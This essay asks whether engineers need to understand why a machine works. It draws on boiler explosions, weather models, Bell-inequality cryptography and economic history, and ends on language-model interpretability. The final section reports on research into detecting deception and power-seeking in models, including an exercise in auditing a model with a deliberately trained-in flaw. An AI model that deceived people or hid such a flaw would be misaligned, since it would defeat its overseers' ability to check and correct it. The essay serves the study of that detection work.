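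In his essay *Quantum Non-Realism*, Yudkowsky accepts "shut up and calculate" as the best policy for someone who doesn't know what the equations of quantum theory mean. But he objects that "I don't know what they mean" soon turns into "they don't mean anything", which is a positive claim that no experiment has supported. He argues that equations that predict so well must be connected somehow to whatever produces the results. This argument is sound, but it neither depends on nor supports his belief in many worlds.

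Some physicists reply that there is nothing left to explain. Echenique-Robba discusses Nico van Kampen, who in 2008 called the continuing debate a scandal and gave his own solution to the measurement problem in two paragraphs. A few years later, physicists who regarded van Kampen as a teacher published a detailed, 166-page treatment along similar lines. Given that length, Echenique-Robba doubts that the solution is obvious.

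### Bell's theorem

The best evidence that such questions can matter to technology comes from John Bell, a physicist at CERN. He admired Bohmian mechanics but noticed that it allows a measurement on one particle to instantly affect another far away. In 1964 he asked whether every theory in which particles have definite properties must share this feature.

The standard version of his argument, from 1969, uses two laboratories that each receive one of a pair of particles. The first laboratory measures either A or A′ and the second either B or B′, and every result is +1 or −1. Suppose each pair carries the answers to all four measurements in advance, and neither laboratory's choice affects the other's result. For any pair, consider

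A × (B − B′) + A′ × (B + B′)

One bracket must be zero and the other must be +2 or −2, so the whole expression is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts up to 2√2 (about 2.83) for *entangled* particles, which share a single wave function. Experiments from 1972 onwards have agreed with quantum theory, and in 2015 several groups ran experiments that closed the main loopholes at the same time. Einstein hoped for a theory in which particles have fixed measurement outcomes before they are measured and influence only their surroundings. No such theory can match these results unless the choice of measurements is linked to the particles in advance.

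For nearly thirty years the theorem had no practical use. In 1991 Artur Ekert, then at Oxford, pointed out that it could reveal an eavesdropper. Two people who want a secret key can measure entangled particles and keep the results. If their average, S, is above 2, the results cannot all have existed beforehand, so nobody can have held a complete copy. In 2007 Antonio Acín and colleagues calculated how much an eavesdropper could know about each bit, for a broad class of attacks:

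information ≤ h((1 + √(S² ÷ 4 − 1)) ÷ 2)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). At S = 2 the limit is one whole bit, so the eavesdropper may know everything. At 2.5 it is about 0.54 of a bit, and at 2.83 it is zero.

The formula does not depend on how the equipment works. This allows *device-independent* cryptography, in which users can test a machine from its inputs and outputs even if they bought it from someone they distrust. In 2022 a group at Oxford used two trapped ions, two metres apart, to produce a key of 95,628 bits in about eight hours. The users still have to assume that nothing leaks out of their laboratories, that they choose their measurements at random, and that the eavesdropper is also subject to quantum mechanics. Under those assumptions, the black-box test guarantees security even against attacks nobody has tried, because a theorem relates the measured number to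 what any eavesdropper could know.

Bell's case shows that questions about interpretation can lead to useful technology, but it doesn't show that engineers need to answer them. Cryptographers use the same formula whether they favour the Copenhagen or the many-worlds interpretation. Quantum information has also influenced the study of foundations. Physics World reports that 76 per cent of 33 specialists polled in 2011 called it a breath of fresh air for that field.

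Quantum computing has a similarly mixed history. David Deutsch, who described a universal quantum computer in 1985, firmly believed in the many-worlds interpretation and thought such a machine would be hard to explain without it. But Feynman had proposed computers built from quantum parts a few years earlier, because ordinary computers could not handle the exponential growth of the wave function. He relied only on the formalism to make this argument.

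## What does knowing why a machine works add?

Builders have often got a machine to work before anyone could explain it, so an explanation mostly helps with what they do next. It may let them make the machine safer, predict how it will behave in untested conditions, or use the same knowledge to invent something else. But finding an explanation takes time and money that they could spend on more trials.

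### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, describes the problem in her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths at about 3,270.

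Leveson writes that engineers quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder but knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or why boilers burst. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that would melt if the boiler overheated, yet the number of explosions kept rising. She blames this partly on gaps in their knowledge and partly on owners and crews, who could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

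*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that steamboat crews had noticed that explosions tended to follow low water in the boiler, but didn't know why. One theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that fresh water boiled so violently when it met very hot steam that it burst the boiler. Anyone who believed the second theory had a reason not to refill a boiler that was running low. Many steamboat men also thought that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion, so a slow rise would not have worried them.

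In 1830, after an explosion at Memphis killed about 60 people, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to test these theories. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the experiments. A team under Alexander Dallas Bache built a 14-inch glass boiler, in which they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They found that water did not split into gases. When they injected water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water made it fall further. This happened because of latent heat. Boiling a pound of water at these pressures takes nearly 900 BTU, while cooling a pound of steam by 100 °F releases only about 50. The team also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure gradually, which showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

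Another group at the Institute measured how heat affects the strength of iron and copper, which helps explain the danger of low water. The steam pulls the wall of a cylindrical boiler apart with a stress of

stress = p × d ÷ (2t)

where p is the pressure, d the diameter of the boiler and t the thickness of its wall. A typical boiler on the western rivers was 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch the stress is

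110 × 42 ÷ 0.5 = 9,240 pounds per square inch

Cool wrought iron breaks at around 50,000 pounds per square inch, so the margin is wide, even allowing for weaker riveted seams. At this pressure the boiling water keeps the iron near 345 °F. But if the water level drops below the metal that the fire heats, the iron can get red-hot and lose most of its strength. The boiler may then burst at its ordinary working pressure, and a safety valve won't prevent it.

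Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, but the fire kept boiling the water away. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump, called a "doctor", that kept filling the boilers at the dock.

Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates for the western rivers, adjusted for the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table shows the average of these yearly rates in each period.

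| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1830–1838 | 2.9 | 31 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

The explosion rate fell by about four-fifths before any effective regulation. Much of the fall probably came from small improvements that boilermakers, engineers and captains made by trial and error, and people died in many of the trials. Few of them had read the Franklin Institute's findings. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies, and the findings did not circulate widely until a government report summarised them in 1849.

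Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but gave the inspectors no criteria, and their only income was the $5 a boat's owner paid per inspection. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no detectable effect once they allowed for the existing trend.

A much stricter law followed in 1852. Inspectors had to license engineers and test every boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The law also required an adequate water supply and a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per person-mile averaged little more than a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend.

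The effect of the science is hard to separate from the effect of the law. The Franklin Institute had recommended inspections, minimum standards for safety devices and qualifications for engineers, so some of the 1852 requirements followed its advice. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding and publishing research than by regulating. But their statistics do not measure what crews knew, and the research was published more widely only three years before the law.

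The government-funded scientific research also led to at least one bad safety device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn the engineer that the boiler was too hot. By 1855 the Treasury had installed the guard on hundreds of steamboats, but it apparently worked badly. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and had got rid of them by the early 1860s. The designers knew that overheating was dangerous, but they still needed a reliable way to detect it.

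Enforcement mattered as well. According to Leveson, boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. Engineers in both countries could read the same science, but Britain had been enforcing high standards since the late nineteenth century. Inspectors who knew the mechanism knew what to look for, and that knowledge saved lives when somebody had the power to act on it.

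### Forecasting weather that nobody has seen

Forecasters can now compare models based on physical laws with models that learn from past weather. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how it changes, a few minutes at a time. A learned model is a neural network that adjusts millions of internal numbers until it can predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. It typically trains on about forty years of reconstructed weather, and most learned models do not contain the equations of motion.

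The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, IFS, since 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS beats IFS on most measures. Its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which amounts to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately, but it tends to underestimate their strength, so its errors in strength are generally larger than those of IFS.

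An accurate forecast doesn't require a model that represents the mechanism. An early version of AIFS got part of the mechanism wrong. Its vertical winds were too strong near the top of the atmosphere in the Hadley circulation, in which warm air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that a new version corrects this, but that such corrections did not directly lead to better forecast scores.

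The learned model still relies on physics. It trains on weather reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model, and each AIFS forecast starts from IFS's estimate of current conditions. When ECMWF prepared an upgrade to IFS, that estimate changed substantially, and the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. The weather had not changed, but the input was now outside the range on which the model had been tested. Retraining the network on a few months of the new data solved most of the problem, though a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. ECMWF is also trying to remove part of this dependence, and its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes experimental forecasts that a network makes directly from observations.

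It matters more whether a learned model can forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. The equations of motion still hold when a temperature passes the old record, but a network may have no basis for a forecast beyond that point. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FourCastNet, a learned model. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind.

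Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the network after removing strong cyclones in just one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic, from the training data. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so the network could apply what it had learned from the Pacific. In later work, they found that GraphCast, a learned model, had accurately forecast a 2024 storm in Dubai eight days ahead, even though the storm's rainfall was twice the highest in the training data for that region. They attributed this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, and found no sign that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones.

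Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with ECMWF's physics-based forecast on record heat, cold and wind. The learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger for records broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that such models extrapolate poorly.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect model could fail this test if it gives only a single number for each forecast. Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve centred on 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the local record is 40 °C. A model trained to minimise average squared error should forecast 38 °C. The temperature will exceed the record about one time in six, and on those days it will average about 41 °C. If we check only record-breaking days,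 the forecasts will therefore be about 3 degrees too low on average, although nobody could have made better ones from the same information.

A fairer test uses models that give probabilities and counts false alarms as well as missed records. One way to score them is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast chance of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 16 per cent chance scores about 0.71 if the record falls and 0.03 if it doesn't. A forecaster who exaggerates the danger every day therefore gains on the record days but loses on all the others.

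Van Velthoven and colleagues used this score, and another that accounts for the margin by which a record is broken, to compare four learned models with ECMWF's physics-based one. The models forecast temperature and wind over land in 2022, from two to ten days ahead. A record was any value beyond the local extreme for that month from 1979 to 2021. The learned models did better on record heat and cold at almost every forecast length, whatever the margin. Their lead grew with the margin for heat, partly because the physics-based model predicted too many extreme records, but shrank with the margin for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about heat.

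*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the physics-based forecast by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that creates realistic rainstorms instead of forecasting actual ones. Its developers left the longest and most intense storms out of the training data, and it still generated storms in that range.

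These results weaken the claim that learned models fail whenever the weather breaks a record, but they don't overturn the experiment by Sun and colleagues. A record temperature in Norway may be ordinary in Spain, so a network can forecast local records by reusing what it has seen elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data. The problem with single-number forecasts can't fully explain their result either, because they compared the network with an otherwise identical one that had seen strong cyclones. Nobody seems to have repeated their test on the newer models that forecast probabilities. Until somebody does, physical laws remain the safer guide to conditions that have never been recorded anywhere, although the physics-based model's false alarms about heat show that it makes mistakes there too.

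### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions without knowing what made them move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses:

F = G m₁ m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law also applies to tides, comets and falling stones. By the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to work out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. A table of Uranus's past positions could have shown that something was wrong, but not where to point the telescope.

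In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used orbits to test whether a neural network that predicts well has also learned the underlying law. They trained a network on the paths of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the next positions of planets in new systems very accurately. They then trained it a little further on some examples of the force on a planet, so that it would predict that force. Finally, they used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's force predictions.

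The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting paths but did not carry over to forces. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right. When the program searched for formulas to fit the network's force predictions, it produced ones that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The search method did not cause this failure, because the same search recovered Newton's law from a predictor that had the true masses and positions.

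This experiment tested what the network could easily reuse, not everything it had learned. The result may also depend on the training. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a similar network did form an internal representation of the force when they changed its training in a few ways. The decisive change was to give the network only the most recent positions. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can predict the next point by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, but one given only the last few points has to calculate how the motion is changing.

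Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, compare systems such as GraphCast to ancient devices that predicted eclipses precisely without a theory of gravity. They accept that a model can be extremely useful even if it gets the mechanism wrong. But they worry that a system that only matches data gives little help where data are scarce or people have misread the data, which is where new theories in physics often begin.

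### From one invention to the next

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economic sciences, argues that explanations matter most for keeping invention going. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises his case. Mokyr distinguishes *prescriptive knowledge*, the recipes for making something work, from *propositional knowledge*, which describes regularities in nature and shows why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, people had many good recipes but seldom knew why they worked. This made the recipes hard to build on, and people wasted effort on projects such as perpetual motion machines, which the right theory would have shown to be impossible. Once each kind of knowledge began to contribute to the other, one improvement led to another and economic growth no longer stalled.

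Steel is one piece of evidence, and the Nobel Prize account attributes it partly to understanding how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could make steel cheaply by blowing air through the molten metal, but other manufacturers who tried his method got brittle metal because their iron contained more phosphorus than the iron he happened to use. Chemists identified phosphorus as the cause, and in the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and his cousin Percy Gilchrist solved the problem by lining the furnace with a material that helped lime draw the phosphorus out. Manufacturers could then make steel from huge deposits of ore that had been useless for Bessemer's method.

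Canned food is another of Mokyr's examples. By the early 1800s, Nicolas Appert had learned to preserve food by sealing it in jars and heating it, decades before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause decay. For most of the 19th century, canners could only guess how long to heat each food, and batches sometimes spoiled. In the 1890s, Samuel Prescott and William Underwood found bacteria in spoiled cans that could survive boiling, and measured how long the heat took to reach the middle of a can. Canners could then work out a safe time and temperature for a new product.

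An explanation can also persuade people to adopt something that works. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate among mothers fell from as high as 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. Many doctors still rejected his advice. According to the Nobel Prize account, they might have accepted it sooner if Semmelweis could have shown that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

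The economic historian Robert Allen disagrees with Mokyr about what started the Industrial Revolution. In a 2009 book, Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour by burning fuel. He looked for links between 79 important inventors and the science of their time, and found them for only about half. Links were rarest in industries such as textiles, where the new spinning machines drew little on scientific theory. The Cornish engine builders, who improved their engines for decades without a sound theory of heat, also fit Allen's account better than Mokyr's. Allen's argument is strongest for the first decades of industrialisation. It explains less about why invention continued for two centuries, which is Mokyr's main question, and steel and canning come from that later period.

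Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked at the question statistically in *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004). They thought science would help most when an invention's parts affect one another strongly, because changing one part then upsets the others and it is hard to improve them one at a time. They studied about 17,000 US patents from May and June 1990. The patent office sorts inventions into detailed subclasses, and Fleming and Sorenson treated these as the components that an inventor had combined. For each subclass they calculated how easily inventors had combined it with others in the past:

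E = number of other subclasses it had appeared with ÷ number of earlier patents in it

The coupling of a patent's parts was then

K = number of subclasses on the patent ÷ sum of their E values

A patent that combines two subclasses, each with an E of 0.5, has a K of 2. If each E is 0.1, K is 10, which suggests that the parts are much harder to fit together. Fleming and Sorenson recorded whether each patent cited scientific literature, and measured the patent's usefulness by how many later patents cited it.

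Science helped inventors little when they combined loosely coupled parts and much more when the parts were tightly coupled, as Fleming and Sorenson had predicted. Fleming and Sorenson compare science to a map, which helps an inventor go more directly towards a useful combination and keep going after early failures. The result fits the history of the transistor. When the Bell group's first device failed, the theory of surface states gave them a specific problem to solve.

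Patents are an imperfect measure of this. A patent may cite a paper its inventor never used, and later citations measure an invention's influence rather than how well it worked. Better funding may also lead laboratories both to read more science and to produce better inventions. But patents don't record the dead ends that science helped inventors avoid, so the study may have missed some of the benefit.

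### What a model costs

In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, John Wentworth compares a mechanistic model to a capital investment because it takes a lot of work to build and then makes every later task easier. In his example, someone who needs to cross a maze once can try paths until one works. But suppose a long chain of walls with a single gap divides the maze in two. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, but whoever finds it then knows that every route between the two halves has to use that gap, wherever the route starts and ends.

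A simple calculation shows when the investment pays. Suppose that adjusting each new machine by trial and error takes 10 trials. Building a model takes 100 trials, after which each machine needs only one, to check the model's answer. For n machines, the numbers of trials are

trial and error: 10n

model: 100 + n

For eleven machines, trial and error takes 110 trials and the model takes 111. For twelve, trial and error takes 120 and the model takes 112, so the model takes fewer trials in total from the twelfth machine on. In general, this happens once the number of machines is greater than the model's initial trials divided by the trials it saves on each machine, which here is 100 ÷ 9.

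The attempt to build a model may also fail. If there is a 50% chance that the 100 trials teach the builder nothing, the average total for n machines rises to 100 + 5.5n trials, and the attempt saves trials on average only if the builder makes at least 23 machines. Wentworth accepts that models are expensive and risky, and writes that trial and error is the better choice for a start-up with six months to show results.

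He argues that the benefits of a mechanistic model tend to be permanent, while the results of trial and error lose their value as conditions change. For example, manioc cooks who know about cyanide can test a new recipe for it, while those who know only the traditional method cannot. This is true of correct models, but some models are wrong. The Wrights inherited a coefficient of air pressure that had misled people since 1759, and Palmer concluded from caloric theory that the best Cornish engines were impossible.

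In *When Gears Go Wrong*, the LessWrong writer mr-hire replies that most mechanistic models are not worth the effort outside a person's main field and most important problems. For everything else, he recommends learning what kind of problem a model can handle and what kind of answer it gives. He estimates that this brings 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the work. Anyone who later needs some of the details can learn those or hire an expert.

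The percentages are a rule of thumb, and mr-hire says he is partly playing devil's advocate. A member of his audience also objected that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs may not recognise when it would help them. But mr-hire doesn't really contradict Wentworth, because both accept that a model is worth more the more often someone uses it. Mr-hire just thinks most people will use most models too rarely for them to be worth learning. He is also talking about one person's learning, whereas a company can spread the work of building a model over thousands of machines, and everyone who builds boilers can use the Franklin Institute's findings.

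Builders can also combine understanding with trial and error, as Wentworth points out. A rough understanding can show which trials are worth making, and trials can settle what it leaves open. Suppose a rough model takes 20 trials to build and cuts the adjustment of each machine from 10 trials to 5.

| Machines | Trial and error only | Rough model and some trials | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 101 |
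| 5 | 50 | 45 | 105 |
| 12 | 120 | 80 | 112 |
| 21 | 210 | 125 | 121 |

The combination is the cheapest choice from the fifth machine to the nineteenth, and the full model becomes cheaper only at the twenty-first. The Wrights did roughly this when they kept the form of the lift formula and measured its coefficients in a wind tunnel. Similarly, ECMWF's engineers let their weather model learn how the atmosphere moves but built in a few physical limits, such as that rainfall can never be negative. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), these limits substantially improved the model's rain forecasts.

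## What follows for AI systems whose inner workings are not fully understood?

Companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, leave even more to training than ECMWF does with its weather model. They know exactly how they made a model and can measure what it does, but they can explain only part of how it works. People who disagree about whether this matters have often cited the history of engines.

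### What is known and what is not

A language model predicts how a text will continue. A program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then transform these lists. A typical step is

y = W₂ f(W₁ x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list that enters the step and y is the list that leaves it. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ hold adjustable numbers called *weights*, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Other steps mix information between tokens. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

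Training sets the weights, which start out random. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error, or *loss*, is

L = −ln p

This is 4.6 if p was 1 per cent and 0.7 if p was 50 per cent. The program then moves every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training use other scores, which reward answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly.

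Developers have a complete low-level model of an AI system, which nobody has for an airliner. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out that whoever owns the computer can see every simulated neuron, every connection and which neurons become active when the AI answers. But developers can't explain what the trained weights compute in a way that would let anyone predict an answer without running the model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose those words. The theory of bicycles has a similar gap, because its equations are right but nobody can see their consequences at a glance. However, those equations need only 25 measurements of the bicycle, while a large model has billions of weights.

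Developers also have empirical rules. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted their losses with

L = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that they measured. A developer can use such a formula to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text, much as a designer used Durand and Lesley's propeller charts. It predicts the average loss, but not whether the model will be able to write a working program or will lie to its user.

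### The alchemy dispute

Researchers were arguing about this gap years before ChatGPT. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that the field was accumulating tricks that worked but that nobody could explain. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) notes that alchemists apparently made many practical discoveries too. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) says that he and Rahimi did not intend the word as an insult.

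One of their examples was *batch normalisation*, which rescales the numbers passing through a network:

x̂ = (x − μ) ÷ σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of x over a batch of training examples. Networks train much faster with it. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer from shifting as the earlier layers changed. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by adding random shifts after the rescaling. The networks still trained about as well, so the inventors' explanation was probably wrong. This was the kind of work Recht had asked for. By rigour he meant mainly controlled experiments, and he complained that researchers had settled for beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work".

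Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering artefacts have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

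LeCun lists technologies that preceded theory, but he counts only the last relevant theory to arrive. Radio preceded information theory, but Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the 1880s to test Maxwell's equations. Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The telescope is a better example of technology preceding theory, because Dutch spectacle makers had it by 1608, almost thirty years before Descartes published the law of refraction.

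His evidence from machine learning is stronger. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer, although in practice it usually did. LeCun compared their preference for methods with proofs to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Like Palmer's calculation about the Cornish engines, this shows that an incomplete theory can lead people to reject something that works.

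In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field. He wanted people who were good at them to publish simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn from more than complete working models. The two men disagreed more about whether "it worked" is an adequate reason to give in a scientific paper than about history.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, side with Rahimi. They discuss a network that produces credit scores. Anyone can inspect its arithmetic without learning why a particular person got their score. They also draw on *externalism*, the view that what a word or thought means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. If that holds for AI, a full list of a network's internal steps would not be enough to determine what those steps represent, which would also depend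 on where the training data came from and how people use the network.

### Did the mathematics have to come first?

The steam engine came up again in late 2021, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing whether an AI could invent nanotechnology without thinking deeply. Ngo compared the problem to building cars. He wrote that a car has thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and that some deep principles govern its engine but were not crucial to building early versions. Ngo conceded the point after Yudkowsky replied that this was "not historically true at all", because steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat.

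Yudkowsky conceded too much, since Newcomen's engine and the Cornish improvements both came before a sound theory of heat. He was more convincing when he added that engineers have needed mathematics to design engines, even if a mechanic can work on an existing one without it. Watt, for example, relied on measured quantities of heat.

The history matters less to Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument than it first appears, because they were discussing whether a system could do science with a great many shallow steps or would have to invent new concepts. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out like the board game Go, which AI had mastered with fairly shallow thinking. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics is shallower than science, but pointed out that "Go has fallen and Math has not".

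On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, with supporting proofs. Ngo was right that mathematics was within reach, but we can't tell from the manuscripts whether the model's thinking was shallow, because that depends on its mechanism. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) separates understanding a result from understanding how an AI produced it. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, or have a computer check it, without knowing anything about the network that wrote it.

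### Looking inside

Most of what people ask AI to produce does not come with a proof that it is correct, and Amodei argues that developers therefore need to see inside their models. He calls their lack of understanding of how these models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is an overstatement, since smiths made magnets for centuries without any correct idea of why iron stays magnetic. But a neural network is more like Thompson's evolved circuit than like a steam engine, because nobody chose its individual parts. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are grown more than built.

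*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which parts of a network do what. Researchers hoped at first that each neuron, meaning one number in a layer's list, would stand for one concept. Some do, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated ones. Anthropic's researchers call the cause *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts as, for instance,

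(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

These patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is active at a time, the pattern shows which one, but the first neuron is part of all three patterns.

To untangle the concepts, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each list of activity x as a sum of a few of them, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on that are never negative. Training minimises

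|x − Σ fᵢ dᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many entries, so most strengths end up at zero. Each dictionary entry is called a *feature*, and researchers guess what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion, so these could be only 3 per cent of the total. When the researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. They have also traced chains of features, which gives them a mechanistic model of one small part of what the network does. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California,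 it answered Sacramento.

Amodei hopes to develop this into an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds a tendency to deceive or seek power even in very advanced systems. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, but worried that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wants the scan because behaviour is poor evidence about deception, and he compares relying on it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

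Anthropic has tried a small version of such a check. One team deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and four other teams tried to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025 that three of the four succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The team that failed was the only one limited to talking to the model. However, the successful teams could search the model's training data as well as examine its internals, so the exercise doesn't show how much examining the internals helped.

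### Are neurons the wrong level?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott replied within weeks in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard an AI model as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't capture everything a leading model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If the explanation were complete, nobody would need so large a model. They expect it to leave out the unusual cases, where the dangers often lie.

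They also cite the field's record. One popular technique highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision, but its output hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In a language model called BERT, one neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers took months to find some of the components behind a single task in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and those components explained less when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

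Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which starts from patterns across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher records a network's activity while it processes honest and dishonest statements, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = average(honest) − average(dishonest)

Activity along the direction d suggests that the model is being honest, and adding some of d to the activity can make the model more honest. This method works at a higher level than single neurons, but so does a sparse autoencoder, whose features are also directions across many neurons, so the two approaches are more alike than the argument about levels implies.

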